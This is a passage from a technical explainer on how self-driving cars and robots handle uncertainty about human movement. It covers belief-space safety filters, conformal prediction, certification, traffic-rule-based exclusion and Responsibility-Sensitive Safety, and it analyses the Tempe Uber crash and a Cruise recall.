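Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 4 metres per second and the car starts by treating the two types as equally likely. Each observation of a rider waiting at the kerb is 1.65 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider. After three observations, the car's belief that the person is a rider has fallen to 18 percent, below the 20 percent threshold, so the car excludes that type. If the rider then pulls away smoothly, that belief can't start to recover until their speed passes 2 metres per second. Only a rider can go that fast, so by then a rider who has done nothing wrong has broken the condition.

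The belief can also recover quickly. In this example, a single observation of 8 metres per second brings it back to even odds. Whether the car is still safe depends on its position by then, since it may already have pulled into a spot that is safe only if the person moves at a pedestrian's speed.

The problem persists with a more sophisticated predictor. Hu and colleagues also tested their method with Motion Transformer, a neural network that outputs 64 possible trajectories for another car. At a simulated junction, the opponent learned to intercept the robot car by making small movements that greatly changed the network's predictions. The belief-space filter still got the robot car through, while a planner that replanned around each new prediction crashed. Hu and colleagues trained and tested the filter at only one junction.

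### What happens when the condition fails?

A small version of the road-crossing problem has only five dimensions, so Hu and colleagues could solve it accurately on a grid. The car excluded types it considered less than 20 percent probable. In 1,000 trials, people met the condition, taking only actions that fitted a type the car had not excluded. In another 1,000, they could also take actions that fitted only an excluded type, provided the car considered that type at least 5 percent probable.

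| Planner | Failures, condition met | Failures, condition broken | Average time, condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Permanently discards unlikely types | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Worst-case | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Belief-space filter | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

These results match the theory. The belief-space filter took about a quarter less time than worst-case planning and was equally safe as long as the condition held. When the condition failed, only worst-case planning still avoided every collision.

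For the larger, 18-dimensional version, Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate both filters. In the later comparison described above, Hu reported completion rates of 99.8 percent for the belief-space filter and 37.6 percent for the filter that ignored belief. These rates match the share of trials in the original paper that didn't run out of time, including those that ended in a crash. The car finished safely within ten seconds in 94.1 percent of trials with the belief-space filter and 15.4 percent with the other.

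Those trials all used a deceptive person whose actions met the condition. The original paper also reports trials with other simulated people.

| Simulated person | Failures, filter that ignores belief | Failures, belief-space filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, condition met | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, free to break the condition | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, but not trained to exploit the belief | 7.4% | 1.0% |
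| Walking to a goal, with some error | 5.2% | 0.5% |

In Hu's figures, the belief-space filter's advantage over the filter that ignored belief depends heavily on the test condition. When the deceptive person could take excluded actions, the belief-space filter failed more than four times as often. With people who were simply walking somewhere, a condition more relevant to ordinary traffic, it failed a tenth as often.

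When the deceptive person had more freedom, the failure rate of the filter that ignores belief fell from 22.3 to 8.1 percent, whereas an ideal opponent could only become more dangerous with more actions to choose from. That filter only approximates worst-case planning, and the opponent was also a learned approximation, trained to exploit the belief-space filter. The percentages therefore describe how particular networks performed against each other, and a better-trained opponent might cause more failures with either filter.

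Both research groups suggest switching to a more cautious filter when the predictions seem unreliable. The trials with excluded actions support this, since the filter that ignored belief failed far less often in them, although it rarely finished in time. But the robot has to switch before the person takes an excluded action, and a rider waiting quietly at the kerb gives it no reason to do so.

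## Can data set the threshold, and what does that guarantee?

Designers chose nearly all the thresholds described so far by hand. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, sets the threshold from data instead. The designer tests the robot's predictor on recordings it was not trained on, measures how far off its predictions were, and makes the prediction set just large enough to contain people's actual behavior at a chosen rate.

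### Sizing a set from past errors

Suppose a designer has recordings of 19 people crossing the two-goal room. For each one, the robot predicts the person's position one second ahead, and the designer measures the distance from the predicted position to the real one. In centimetres, from smallest to largest, the errors are:

4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31, 36, 42, 55, 90

The designer is willing to miss the person 10 percent of the time. The radius of the prediction set is then the p-th smallest error, where:

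p = (n + 1) × (1 − m), rounded up

Here n is the number of recordings and m is the allowed miss rate, so p is 20 × 0.9 = 18 and the radius is 55 centimetres. The robot then draws a circle of that radius around each one-second prediction and guards equally against every position inside it.

The guarantee holds however the predictor was built, although a poor predictor makes the circle larger. Adding a new person's error to the list makes 20 errors. If the new person is the same sort of case as the others, their error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new case in with the old ones would not change any probabilities.

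Low miss rates require a lot of data. At 5 percent, the radius rises to 90 centimetres. At 1 percent, p is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method gives an infinite radius and the robot returns to worst-case planning. The designer would need at least 99 recordings for a 1 percent miss rate and 9,999 for one miss in 10,000.

### From probabilities to a set

A fixed radius wastes information if the predictor also estimates its own uncertainty. Thumm and colleagues, who predict how people move next to a robot arm, therefore divide each error by the predicted spread:

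score = distance from the predicted to the real position / predicted spread

The designer ranks the scores instead of the errors, then sets the radius to the chosen score times the spread. If that score is 3, a prediction with a spread of 10 centimetres gets a 30-centimetre radius, and one with a spread of 25 centimetres gets a 75-centimetre radius. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) uses a similar score to turn a bell-curve forecast of body movement into a 95 percent range for each joint at each moment.

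This combines weighting with exclusion. The model's probabilities shape the set, the data determine where to cut it off, and the robot guards equally against everything inside it. The probabilities don't have to be right. If the predictor always reports half the true spread, for example, the scores double and the radii stay the same. Thumm and colleagues aimed for one miss in 10,000, but sets based directly on their network's bell curves missed 68 times in 10,000. After calibration, the rate fell to 1.6 in 10,000.

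However, the cut-off applies to positions, so the set keeps the shape of the weighted prediction. If that prediction has a gap on the way to an unlisted goal, the set has the same gap.

A designer could instead calibrate δ from recorded walks, scoring each walk by the likelihood of its least likely step, given the robot's belief at that moment. With 19 walks and a 10 percent miss rate, δ would be the second-lowest score, and at least 90 percent of new walks would contain no excluded step. The belief-augmented reachable set would contain those walks in full, provided that the belief updates used to compute it matched the robot's real ones. Calibrating on single steps would not be enough, because if each step independently had a 5 percent chance of falling below δ, 56 percent of 16-step walks would include at least one excluded step.

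### Planning with calibrated sets

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) was among the earliest work to use these sets to plan a robot's path. A path has many steps, so the method divides the allowed failure rate among them using Boole's inequality, as some weighting planners do. With a 5 percent limit and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25 percent, which requires at least 399 recordings. The planner must then keep the robot outside the circle around every predicted position.

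If the pedestrians behave like those in the recordings and the planner finds an acceptable path every time it replans, the chance of a violation over the whole journey is at most 5 percent. Only the circles for the next step have to be right, because the robot predicts again before each step. The proof does not show that an acceptable path exists, so it does not help a robot that freezes because it cannot find one.

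In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 new sets of walks (99.6 percent) stayed inside their circles at every step, while the guarantee required 95 percent. Splitting the limit tends to make the circles too large, because someone who leaves one circle will often leave the next one too, and the calculation counts both misses in full.

In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke its distance rule in one of 100 runs. This is a looser test of the theory because Lindemann and colleagues had limited data and calibrated for only 30 of the journey's 60 steps. They also used the smallest of the circles calculated for each look-ahead time, and let the planner relax the distance rule when it could not otherwise find a path.

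### Who does the guarantee cover?

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over people and situations like those in the recordings. It doesn't guarantee 90 percent coverage for each person or each situation.

Suppose the designer now has 1,000 recordings and predicts two positions three seconds ahead, one for each listed goal. The error is the person's distance from the nearer position. In 950 recordings, the person walks to a listed goal and ends up within 30 centimetres of a predicted position. In the other 50, the person walks to the unlisted third place and ends up 1.4 metres from both. With a 10 percent miss rate, the radius is the 901st smallest error, which is at most 30 centimetres. The sets contain the positions of at least 90 percent of people, as guaranteed, but miss everyone who walks to the third place.

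With a 1 percent miss rate, the radius is the 991st smallest error, or 1.4 metres. The circles now cover the people going to the third place, but everyone's circle has about 22 times the area. If nobody in the recordings had walked there, even a very low miss rate would not have revealed the problem.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group of cases the robot can tell apart. Hossain and colleagues describe a version that sizes the ranges by how unfamiliar the movement is to their network. On recorded movement, the most unfamiliar tenth of cases had 1.79 times the average error, so the grouping separates out many of the hard cases. They note that strong guarantees for particular inputs are still hard to achieve. In the two-goal room, the robot cannot put people with an unlisted goal in a separate group, because their first steps look ordinary.

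The guarantee is also an average over the recordings the designer might have collected. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that designers usually collect one set of recordings and use it for every later prediction. The true coverage for one set of recordings follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − v and v, where v is (n + 1) × m, rounded down. With 19 recordings and a 10 percent miss rate, one designer in 20 will get a radius that covers less than 77 percent of people. With 999 recordings, the equivalent figure is 88 percent.

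### When the robot changes how people move

The recordings also have to show people reacting to the robot as it will behave once it uses the calibrated sets, but those sets are calculated from the recordings. Suppose a designer records people around a robot that keeps no extra distance, and calculates that it needs a margin of 30 centimetres. With that margin, the robot takes wider paths, people respond differently, and the prediction errors change. New recordings then give a new margin, which changes the robot's behaviour again.

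Binny and Dixit call this *endogenous distribution shift*, and they recalibrate repeatedly until the margin settles. Suppose every 10 centimetres of margin changes people's reactions enough to require another 4 centimetres. The calculated margin goes from 30 centimetres to 42, then 46.8, and eventually settles at 50. If every 10 centimetres required another 12, the margin would grow forever. Their proof therefore requires each change in the margin to cause a smaller change in the margin needed. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. But the guarantee applies only once the margin has settled. Until then, the robot in this example would use margins that were too small.

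Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. They start with a radius r large enough to be safe and measure the radius q that people's current behaviour requires. Before the robot uses a smaller radius r′, they add an allowance for how much people might react to the change:

r′ = q + κ · (r − r′), which gives r′ = (q + κ · r) / (1 + κ)

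κ limits how much the required radius can change for each metre of change in the robot's radius. In a simulation with six drones, κ was 0.6. The first radius was 8 metres and the measured requirement was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre.

Another simulation included a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, with a predictor designed to ignore this reaction. The target was 90 percent coverage. A radius calibrated once, about 54 centimetres, contained almost none of the pedestrian's paths. Recalibrating each round without the extra allowance also brought coverage close to zero at first, though it later recovered. With the allowance, coverage stayed on target and the radius settled at about 78 centimetres.

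This method still requires the designer to assume a limit on how strongly anyone will react to a change in the robot's plan, instead of a top walking speed. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that designers can estimate this limit from data, but the estimate could be too low for a pedestrian who panics. The theory also assumes that small changes in the robot's plan cause only limited changes in the person's path, which fits poorly with sudden yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cross in front of a car.

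According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one approach that adjusts its sets while the robot is running guarantees only the long-run average rate of misses. A robot could meet that guarantee even if it rarely missed during a quiet morning in a corridor and then missed repeatedly when a crowd arrived.

#### Not every miss is dangerous

The simulated pedestrian left the prediction set by moving away from the car, so low coverage in that test did not necessarily mean that collisions were likely. In the drone simulation, even the methods without a valid guarantee avoided every collision, because the other drones had learned to keep clear.

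*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about crowds. A pedestrian who steps aside leaves the predicted path but gives the robot more room, so widening the margins would be a mistake, as it was with the polite driver.

Their robot instead estimates whether each person is reacting to it, and moves more boldly when those near its path are reacting. In simulated crowds of 20, its paths were 16.7 percent shorter on average than those of a robot trained to expect no cooperation. Its estimates were right 85 percent of the time. It wrongly classified people who ignored it as reacting 12.6 percent of the time, and it collided in 4.5 percent of runs. The method has no formal guarantee, so it complements calibrated sets but can't replace them.

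### How bad is a miss?

Coverage ignores how far outside the set a person is. *Conformal risk control* limits the average size of a loss instead of how often misses occur. The designer chooses the smallest margin λ for which:

(sum of the recorded losses with margin λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ a

B is the largest possible loss and a is the average loss the designer will accept. For the 19 errors, suppose the loss is the distance by which an error exceeds the margin, and a is 10 centimetres. Someone walking at 0.6 metres per second can be at most 120 centimetres from a one-second prediction, so B is 120. With a margin of 36 centimetres, three of the errors exceed the margin, by 6, 19 and 54 centimetres. These losses add up to 79, and (79 + 120) / 20 is just under 10.

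If the largest error had been 119 centimetres instead of 90, the radius for a 10 percent miss rate would still be 55 centimetres. The margin from risk control would rise from 36 to 47 centimetres because it depends on how large the misses are.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, use conformal risk control in a safety filter. The filter calculates a safety value for each action the robot could take, based on the robot's distance from the person and how quickly that distance is changing. The loss is how much the error in this value exceeds the margin. Successive moments in a walk are not exchangeable, since each depends on the last, so Gonzales and colleagues give older data less weight. This adds an error term that is hard to calculate.

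Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert an average loss into a limit on the probability of harm. The inequality limits how often a loss can be large if its average is small. Even without the error term, if the average loss is 0.01, keeping the chance of failure to at most 1 percent requires an extra margin of 0.01 / 0.01, or 1. By their safety measure, this margin alone would raise the minimum distance between a stationary robot and a stationary person from 1 metre to 1.4 metres.

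They tested the filter in five simulated crowd layouts, with 100 runs each. A model trained on recordings of real pedestrians generated the people's movements.

| Robot | Collisions | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filter without a margin for uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Planner that samples possible paths | 34.4% | 77.6% |
| Filter with a fixed calibrated margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Filter with a margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

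Adjusting the margin improved both safety and progress. With the fixed margin, which was so restrictive that the robot usually failed to arrive, the robot still collided more often than with the adjustable margin.

The researchers aimed for 99 percent safety and acknowledge that the robot fell short. They attribute this to the neural network that chooses the margin while the robot moves, which only approximates the calibrated values. Another possible reason is that their control rule, as written, uses the calibrated margin without the extra amount from Markov's inequality. They also warn that the filter would perform worse if people's behaviour changed after calibration.

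### People next to a robot arm

The trial of calibrated sets by Thumm and colleagues came closest to the standards that industrial machines must meet. Two cameras tracked 13 points on a person's body, and the system predicted each point's position up to 0.4 seconds ahead. The calibrated sets had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, compared with 0.686 for the ISO 13855 sets, which is the 7.6-fold reduction described earlier.

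Misses were about 30 times more common with the smaller sets, at one in 6,000 compared with one in 200,000. These rates apply to a single point on the body at a single moment. Each forecast contains 130 such predictions, and one miss could be enough for an injury. Much of the reduction in volume came from this weaker guarantee. Thumm and colleagues also calibrated a version that should cover all 130 predictions together. Its median volume was 0.413 cubic metres, only 1.7 times smaller than the ISO sets, and its largest sets were bigger than the largest ISO ones.

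The test conditions favour the guarantee in some ways. The recordings came from H36M, the human movement dataset mentioned earlier. The researchers trained the network on five people's movements, used a sixth person's for validation and calibration, and tested it on a seventh's. People can easily move differently, which may be why the sets missed 1.6 times in 10,000 instead of the intended once. The researchers also removed test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the ISO model assumes this never happens.

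Factory operators need to know how often someone might get hurt, so the researchers also estimated the rate of dangerous failures. They took the 436 forecasts in which the person left the set and replayed them at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four of these positions led to a contact that the safety system had judged impossible. The researchers concluded with 99.999 percent confidence that the rate is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁶ that collaborative robots commonly have to meet.

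That leaves a margin of 5 percent, and the result assumes a person is in the arm's way for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, about 2.5 minutes would exceed the limit. The number of placements also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since they all reuse the same 436 failures by one person. Thumm and colleagues say meeting the limit is necessary but not sufficient for certification, which also requires safeguards such as backup hardware.

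In tests with a real arm and a depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. When the camera image or the movement looked unlike the training data, the system reused its previous forecast. This reduced interruptions by 24 percent, but the calibration didn't include reused forecasts, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

### Certifying the whole robot

Designers can also use data to test how often a complete robot fails, without calibrating each prediction. Hu tests the belief-space safety filter this way in the earlier simulation of a car and a deceptive person. The filter excludes some of the person's actions based on the robot's belief.

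Hu started 20,000 simulated encounters from random states that the filter considered safe, ran each for up to ten seconds and counted 438 failures, or 2.2 percent. The true rate could be higher, so the method looks for a failure rate e that would make so few failures very unlikely:

sum of C(N, i) · eⁱ · (1 − e)^(N − i) over i from 0 to k ≤ 0.00001

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N runs if the true rate is e, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With 438 failures, e is 2.66 percent, so the method certifies the filter as at least 97.34 percent safe. The chance that the method certifies too high a safety rate is at most one in 100,000.

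The failures were concentrated in a small share of the runs. In 475 runs, the person did something that the filter had excluded.

| Did the filter allow for the person's actions? | Runs | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Not always | 475 | 338 | 71% |

More than three quarters of the failures therefore came from 2.4 percent of the runs. Making the filter more cautious everywhere would restrict the car in many situations it already handles well. Raising the filter's required safety value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased certified safety only to 98.7 percent.

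Hu instead restricts where the car may use the filter. A separate classifier, trained on a million simulated starting states, predicts whether the filter will allow for all of the person's actions in the coming encounter. The states it approves form the *trusted inference region*. Of another 20,000 runs from states in that region, 107 failed, and the certified safety rose to 99.21 percent. In 101 of those 107, the filter had failed to allow for one of the person's actions, so the classifier had removed most of the dangerous cases but not all.

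#### What happens in the rejected states?

The classifier rejected 4.67 percent of the starting states in a separate test, and the 99.21 percent figure does not cover them. In a rejected state, the car can decline to use the filter, which in a driver-assistance system means handing control back to the driver. Or it can switch to a more conservative filter, if it has one certified as safe in that state.

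The failure counts imply that roughly a third of encounters starting in rejected states would end unsafely if the car used the belief-space filter anyway. A backup that failed in 20 percent of those encounters would bring the overall failure rate to about 1.4 percent, compared with 2.2 percent without the restriction. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the backup, which Hu did not test. Handing over to a driver helps only if the driver has time to react, and there may be too little time if someone is already stepping off the kerb.

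The certificate also applies only to encounters like those in the simulation, with one fixed opponent. Hu argues, plausibly, that ordinary people should be less dangerous than an opponent trained to cause crashes, but failures rose sharply in the original trials when a deceptive person was free to take excluded actions. The proof assumes that using the filter does not change how people behave, and Hu suggests that the methods for interactive environments might remove that assumption.

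In these tests, the designer still chose the 20 percent threshold for ruling out a type of person. Hu suggests using the certification results to tune such thresholds region by region, according to how reliable the robot's inference is. A designer who did this would need to run new simulations for the final certificate, because a filter tuned to pass one set of encounters will look safer on those encounters than on new ones.

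## What happens when traffic rules decide which human actions to exclude?

A calibrated threshold excludes actions that people rarely took in the recordings. *Exclusion by rule* discards an action, whatever its probability, because it is illegal or because nobody could reasonably be expected to foresee it. For example, a car might guard against everything an oncoming driver could do within their own lane, but not against the driver crossing a solid line. The planner doesn't need a list of goals, a belief or a value of δ to apply such a rule.

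Excluding illegal actions often gives different results from excluding unlikely ones. Many drivers go slightly over the speed limit, so a likelihood threshold would keep that action, but a strict legal rule would exclude it. Hardly any drivers turn into a particular field gate, but the legal rule would keep that action because it is allowed. The robot therefore still allows for a driver whose destination is missing from its list, as long as the driver gets there legally.

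### Every legal motion

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a method engineers call *set-based prediction*. The program first computes all the space another car could occupy (the full forward reachable set), then removes the parts the car could reach only by breaking traffic rules.

Removing forbidden areas from a car's reachable set can leave places the car could reach only by breaking the rules. For example, if a car is stuck behind a lorry where overtaking is forbidden, removing the oncoming lane still leaves the road in front of the lorry, which the car could reach only by overtaking. The paper instead applies the rules to whole motions. On a road with a no-passing sign, this gave a smaller region that still contained every legal motion.

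Rules can save a lot of time as well as space. Suppose someone is standing at the kerb, 1.5 metres from the path of a car doing 50 km/h. At the ISO walking speed, they could be in front of the car in 0.94 seconds. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can be sure to stop within that time only if it is driving at 13 km/h or less. If it assumes that nobody steps into the road away from a crossing, it can continue at 50 km/h.

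A planner can limit the risk by no longer assuming that a person will follow a rule once it detects them breaking it. Once the person steps off the kerb, the car guards against every motion they could make from there. This works if the car is at least 19 metres away, which is its stopping distance. If it is less than about 8 metres away, a car of ordinary length will pass before the person reaches its path. If the person steps out while the car is between those distances, a stretch it covers in about 0.8 seconds, the car's reliance on the rule puts them in danger. Yang and colleagues' learned ellipse has the same weakness, because it grows only after a driver has done something new.

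### A way out at every step

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that there are too many traffic situations to verify in advance, even after grouping similar ones. They instead have the car check each planned path while it drives.

The car's ordinary planner proposes a path, and a separate safety layer computes the legal motions of everyone nearby. The layer then looks for a *fail-safe manoeuvre*, which starts from the proposed path and avoids all of those motions. In Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the car follows a proposed path only after verifying it, and otherwise falls back on a fail-safe manoeuvre.

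SARA shield does much the same for robot arms, but a car can't always stop safely, so its manoeuvre has to end in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this kind of check to driving decisions made by a large language model. Its example for motorways is a manoeuvre that ends with the car under the control of a cruise controller that is proved correct.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other people do within the traffic rules. In tests on dangerous urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even when the planner proposing paths did not account for other road users.

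Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) reports over a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series and in simulation. The scenarios included left turns, lane changes in dense traffic and jaywalking pedestrians, and some of the proposed paths were random. Pek also found that the car was not overly conservative in recorded traffic. *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, from TUM, the university where Pek did the work, also reports no loss of driving performance in simulation.

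A planner that ignores traffic is a demanding test of the safety layer, because the layer has to catch every mistake. The tests provide much less evidence about whether other people obey the rules. Even a hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and these scenarios were not a random sample of traffic. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, transport researcher Benjamin Heydecker said the method ensures collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

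### Reasonable care

Other drivers can cause crashes that a car cannot avoid. On a motorway with cars on every side, the car in the middle cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, conclude that a car required to rule out every possible accident would have to stay in the car park.

Their alternative, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, based on five rules:

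1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on right of way when someone else fails to yield.
4. Allow for people who may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, as long as doing so doesn't cause a different one.

Under the fifth rule, the car still has duties towards someone who has broken the other rules. This goes further than legal safety, which guarantees nothing once another person acts illegally.

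#### How far behind?

To apply the rule about hitting someone from behind, the rear car needs a gap large enough to stop in if the car ahead brakes suddenly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set the minimum at:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear and front cars have speeds v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows the rear car to accelerate at up to a during that time, after which it must brake at b_r or harder. The hardest braking it expects from the car ahead is b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

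Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s². If the car ahead can brake at 6 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 33.3, or 32 metres. The table shows how the gap changes with how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake. It also gives the most traffic one lane could carry if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

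| Hardest braking expected from the car ahead | Gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,970 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| 9 m/s² | 43.2 m | 1,510 |
| no limit | 65.4 m | 1,030 |

The last row assumes the car ahead can stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Any finite limit on its braking excludes harder braking that may be physically possible. The Volvo in the Tempe crash could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

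If the rear car keeps a 32-metre gap and the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s², the rear car could hit it at 34 km/h in the worst case the formula allows. But if the rear car held its speed during the response time and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop 19 metres behind the car ahead. The cautious assumptions about the rear car's driving therefore leave some protection when the assumption about the other driver is wrong.

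#### Why not rely on data?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer rules partly because test driving cannot show that a car's accident rate is very low. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and want an automated car to be a thousand times safer. Test driving would take about a billion hours to show this, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and would have to start again after any change to the software. They don't accept simulation as a substitute, because showing that simulated drivers behave like real ones is as hard as validating the car. The same objection applies to Hu's certificate for the belief-space filter.

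The safety proof uses induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, which prevents a collision during the response. The car can check each vehicle ahead separately and obey the strictest limit. Separate checks would fail if the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, since that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

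The proof avoids the need for billions of miles of testing, but only by assuming a limit on how hard other drivers brake. Checking that limit still takes data, though braking is much easier to measure than the rate of fatal accidents.

### What the standard requires

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, so that every driver, human or automated, knows what others may assume. The engineering association IEEE (2022) took a step in this direction with its standard IEEE 2846. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard defines the minimum assumptions about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in an automated car's safety models.

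IEEE's working group says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Developers also need values for parameters such as b_f, and a companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), offers guidance on choosing and validating them for a given context. It also covers updating the assumptions as a situation develops, such as when a car stops assuming that someone will follow a rule they have already broken.

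IEEE lists the 2022 standard as active, with an amendment numbered 2846a-2025. The working group's page describes that amendment as pending publication.

### The Tempe crash

Reasonably foreseeable behaviour includes many illegal actions. Elaine Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, but the NTSB notes that pedestrians regularly cross away from crosswalks. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people who crossed between junctions. Uber trained the operators to expect this.

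The software gave each object a typical goal based on its type and location. It could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian elsewhere. It could still infer from someone's movement that they were crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted motion |
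|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | continues along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | continues along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
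| 1.2 s | bicycle | moves into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate and usually treated her as stationary. When it kept the same classification for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

Adding a goal of jaywalking would therefore probably not have been enough, because the software would have assigned it only to pedestrians. Dropping a rule once someone had broken it might not have worked either, because Herzberg was already on the road when the sensors detected her, and a vehicle in the same place would have been doing nothing illegal. A car has to classify people correctly to apply the right rules to them.

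Guarding against sideways movement by objects of every type would have avoided this problem. The car needed roughly 41 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. It first detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, so it had more than three seconds to start braking.

#### The other faults

The crash had causes besides the prediction. The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

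Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for a second to check for a false alarm and give the operator time to take over. It was also designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact it could no longer prevent. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving, because Uber had found that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

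The NTSB traces several of these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had recently gone from two operators in each car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have shown an operator using a phone. The NTSB also lists Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The missing jaywalking goal was one of many faults, and several of the others would have mattered less if the car had predicted the pedestrian's path. After the crash, Uber let the software assign pedestrians a goal of jaywalking and keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and gradually removed the one-second delay.

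### Later mistakes about intent

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) says that another car was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car predicted that the driver would turn right, into its path, and braked hard partway through its turn. The driver went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

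Here, the lane markings made the prediction worse. The driver could legally only turn right, so a planner that excluded illegal actions would also have wrongly expected a right turn. Dropping only the rules the driver had already broken wouldn't have helped much, because after seeing the driver speed, the planner would have dropped only the speed limit. A planner could instead treat one violation as a reason to doubt that the driver will obey other rules. It would then have kept the possibility of the driver going straight on, though by that point the planner's car may not have had a position that was safe whether the driver turned or went straight.

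According to the report, the police put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise maintained that the lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn, but said its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says the company filed the recall at the suggestion of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With a single event, the true rate could be as high as one in 26,000, at 95 percent confidence. Cruise counted only crashes, so the figure excludes cases where other drivers ignored the lane markings without causing a crash.

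Two later recalls also involved wrong predictions, but in neither did the car rely too much on the law:

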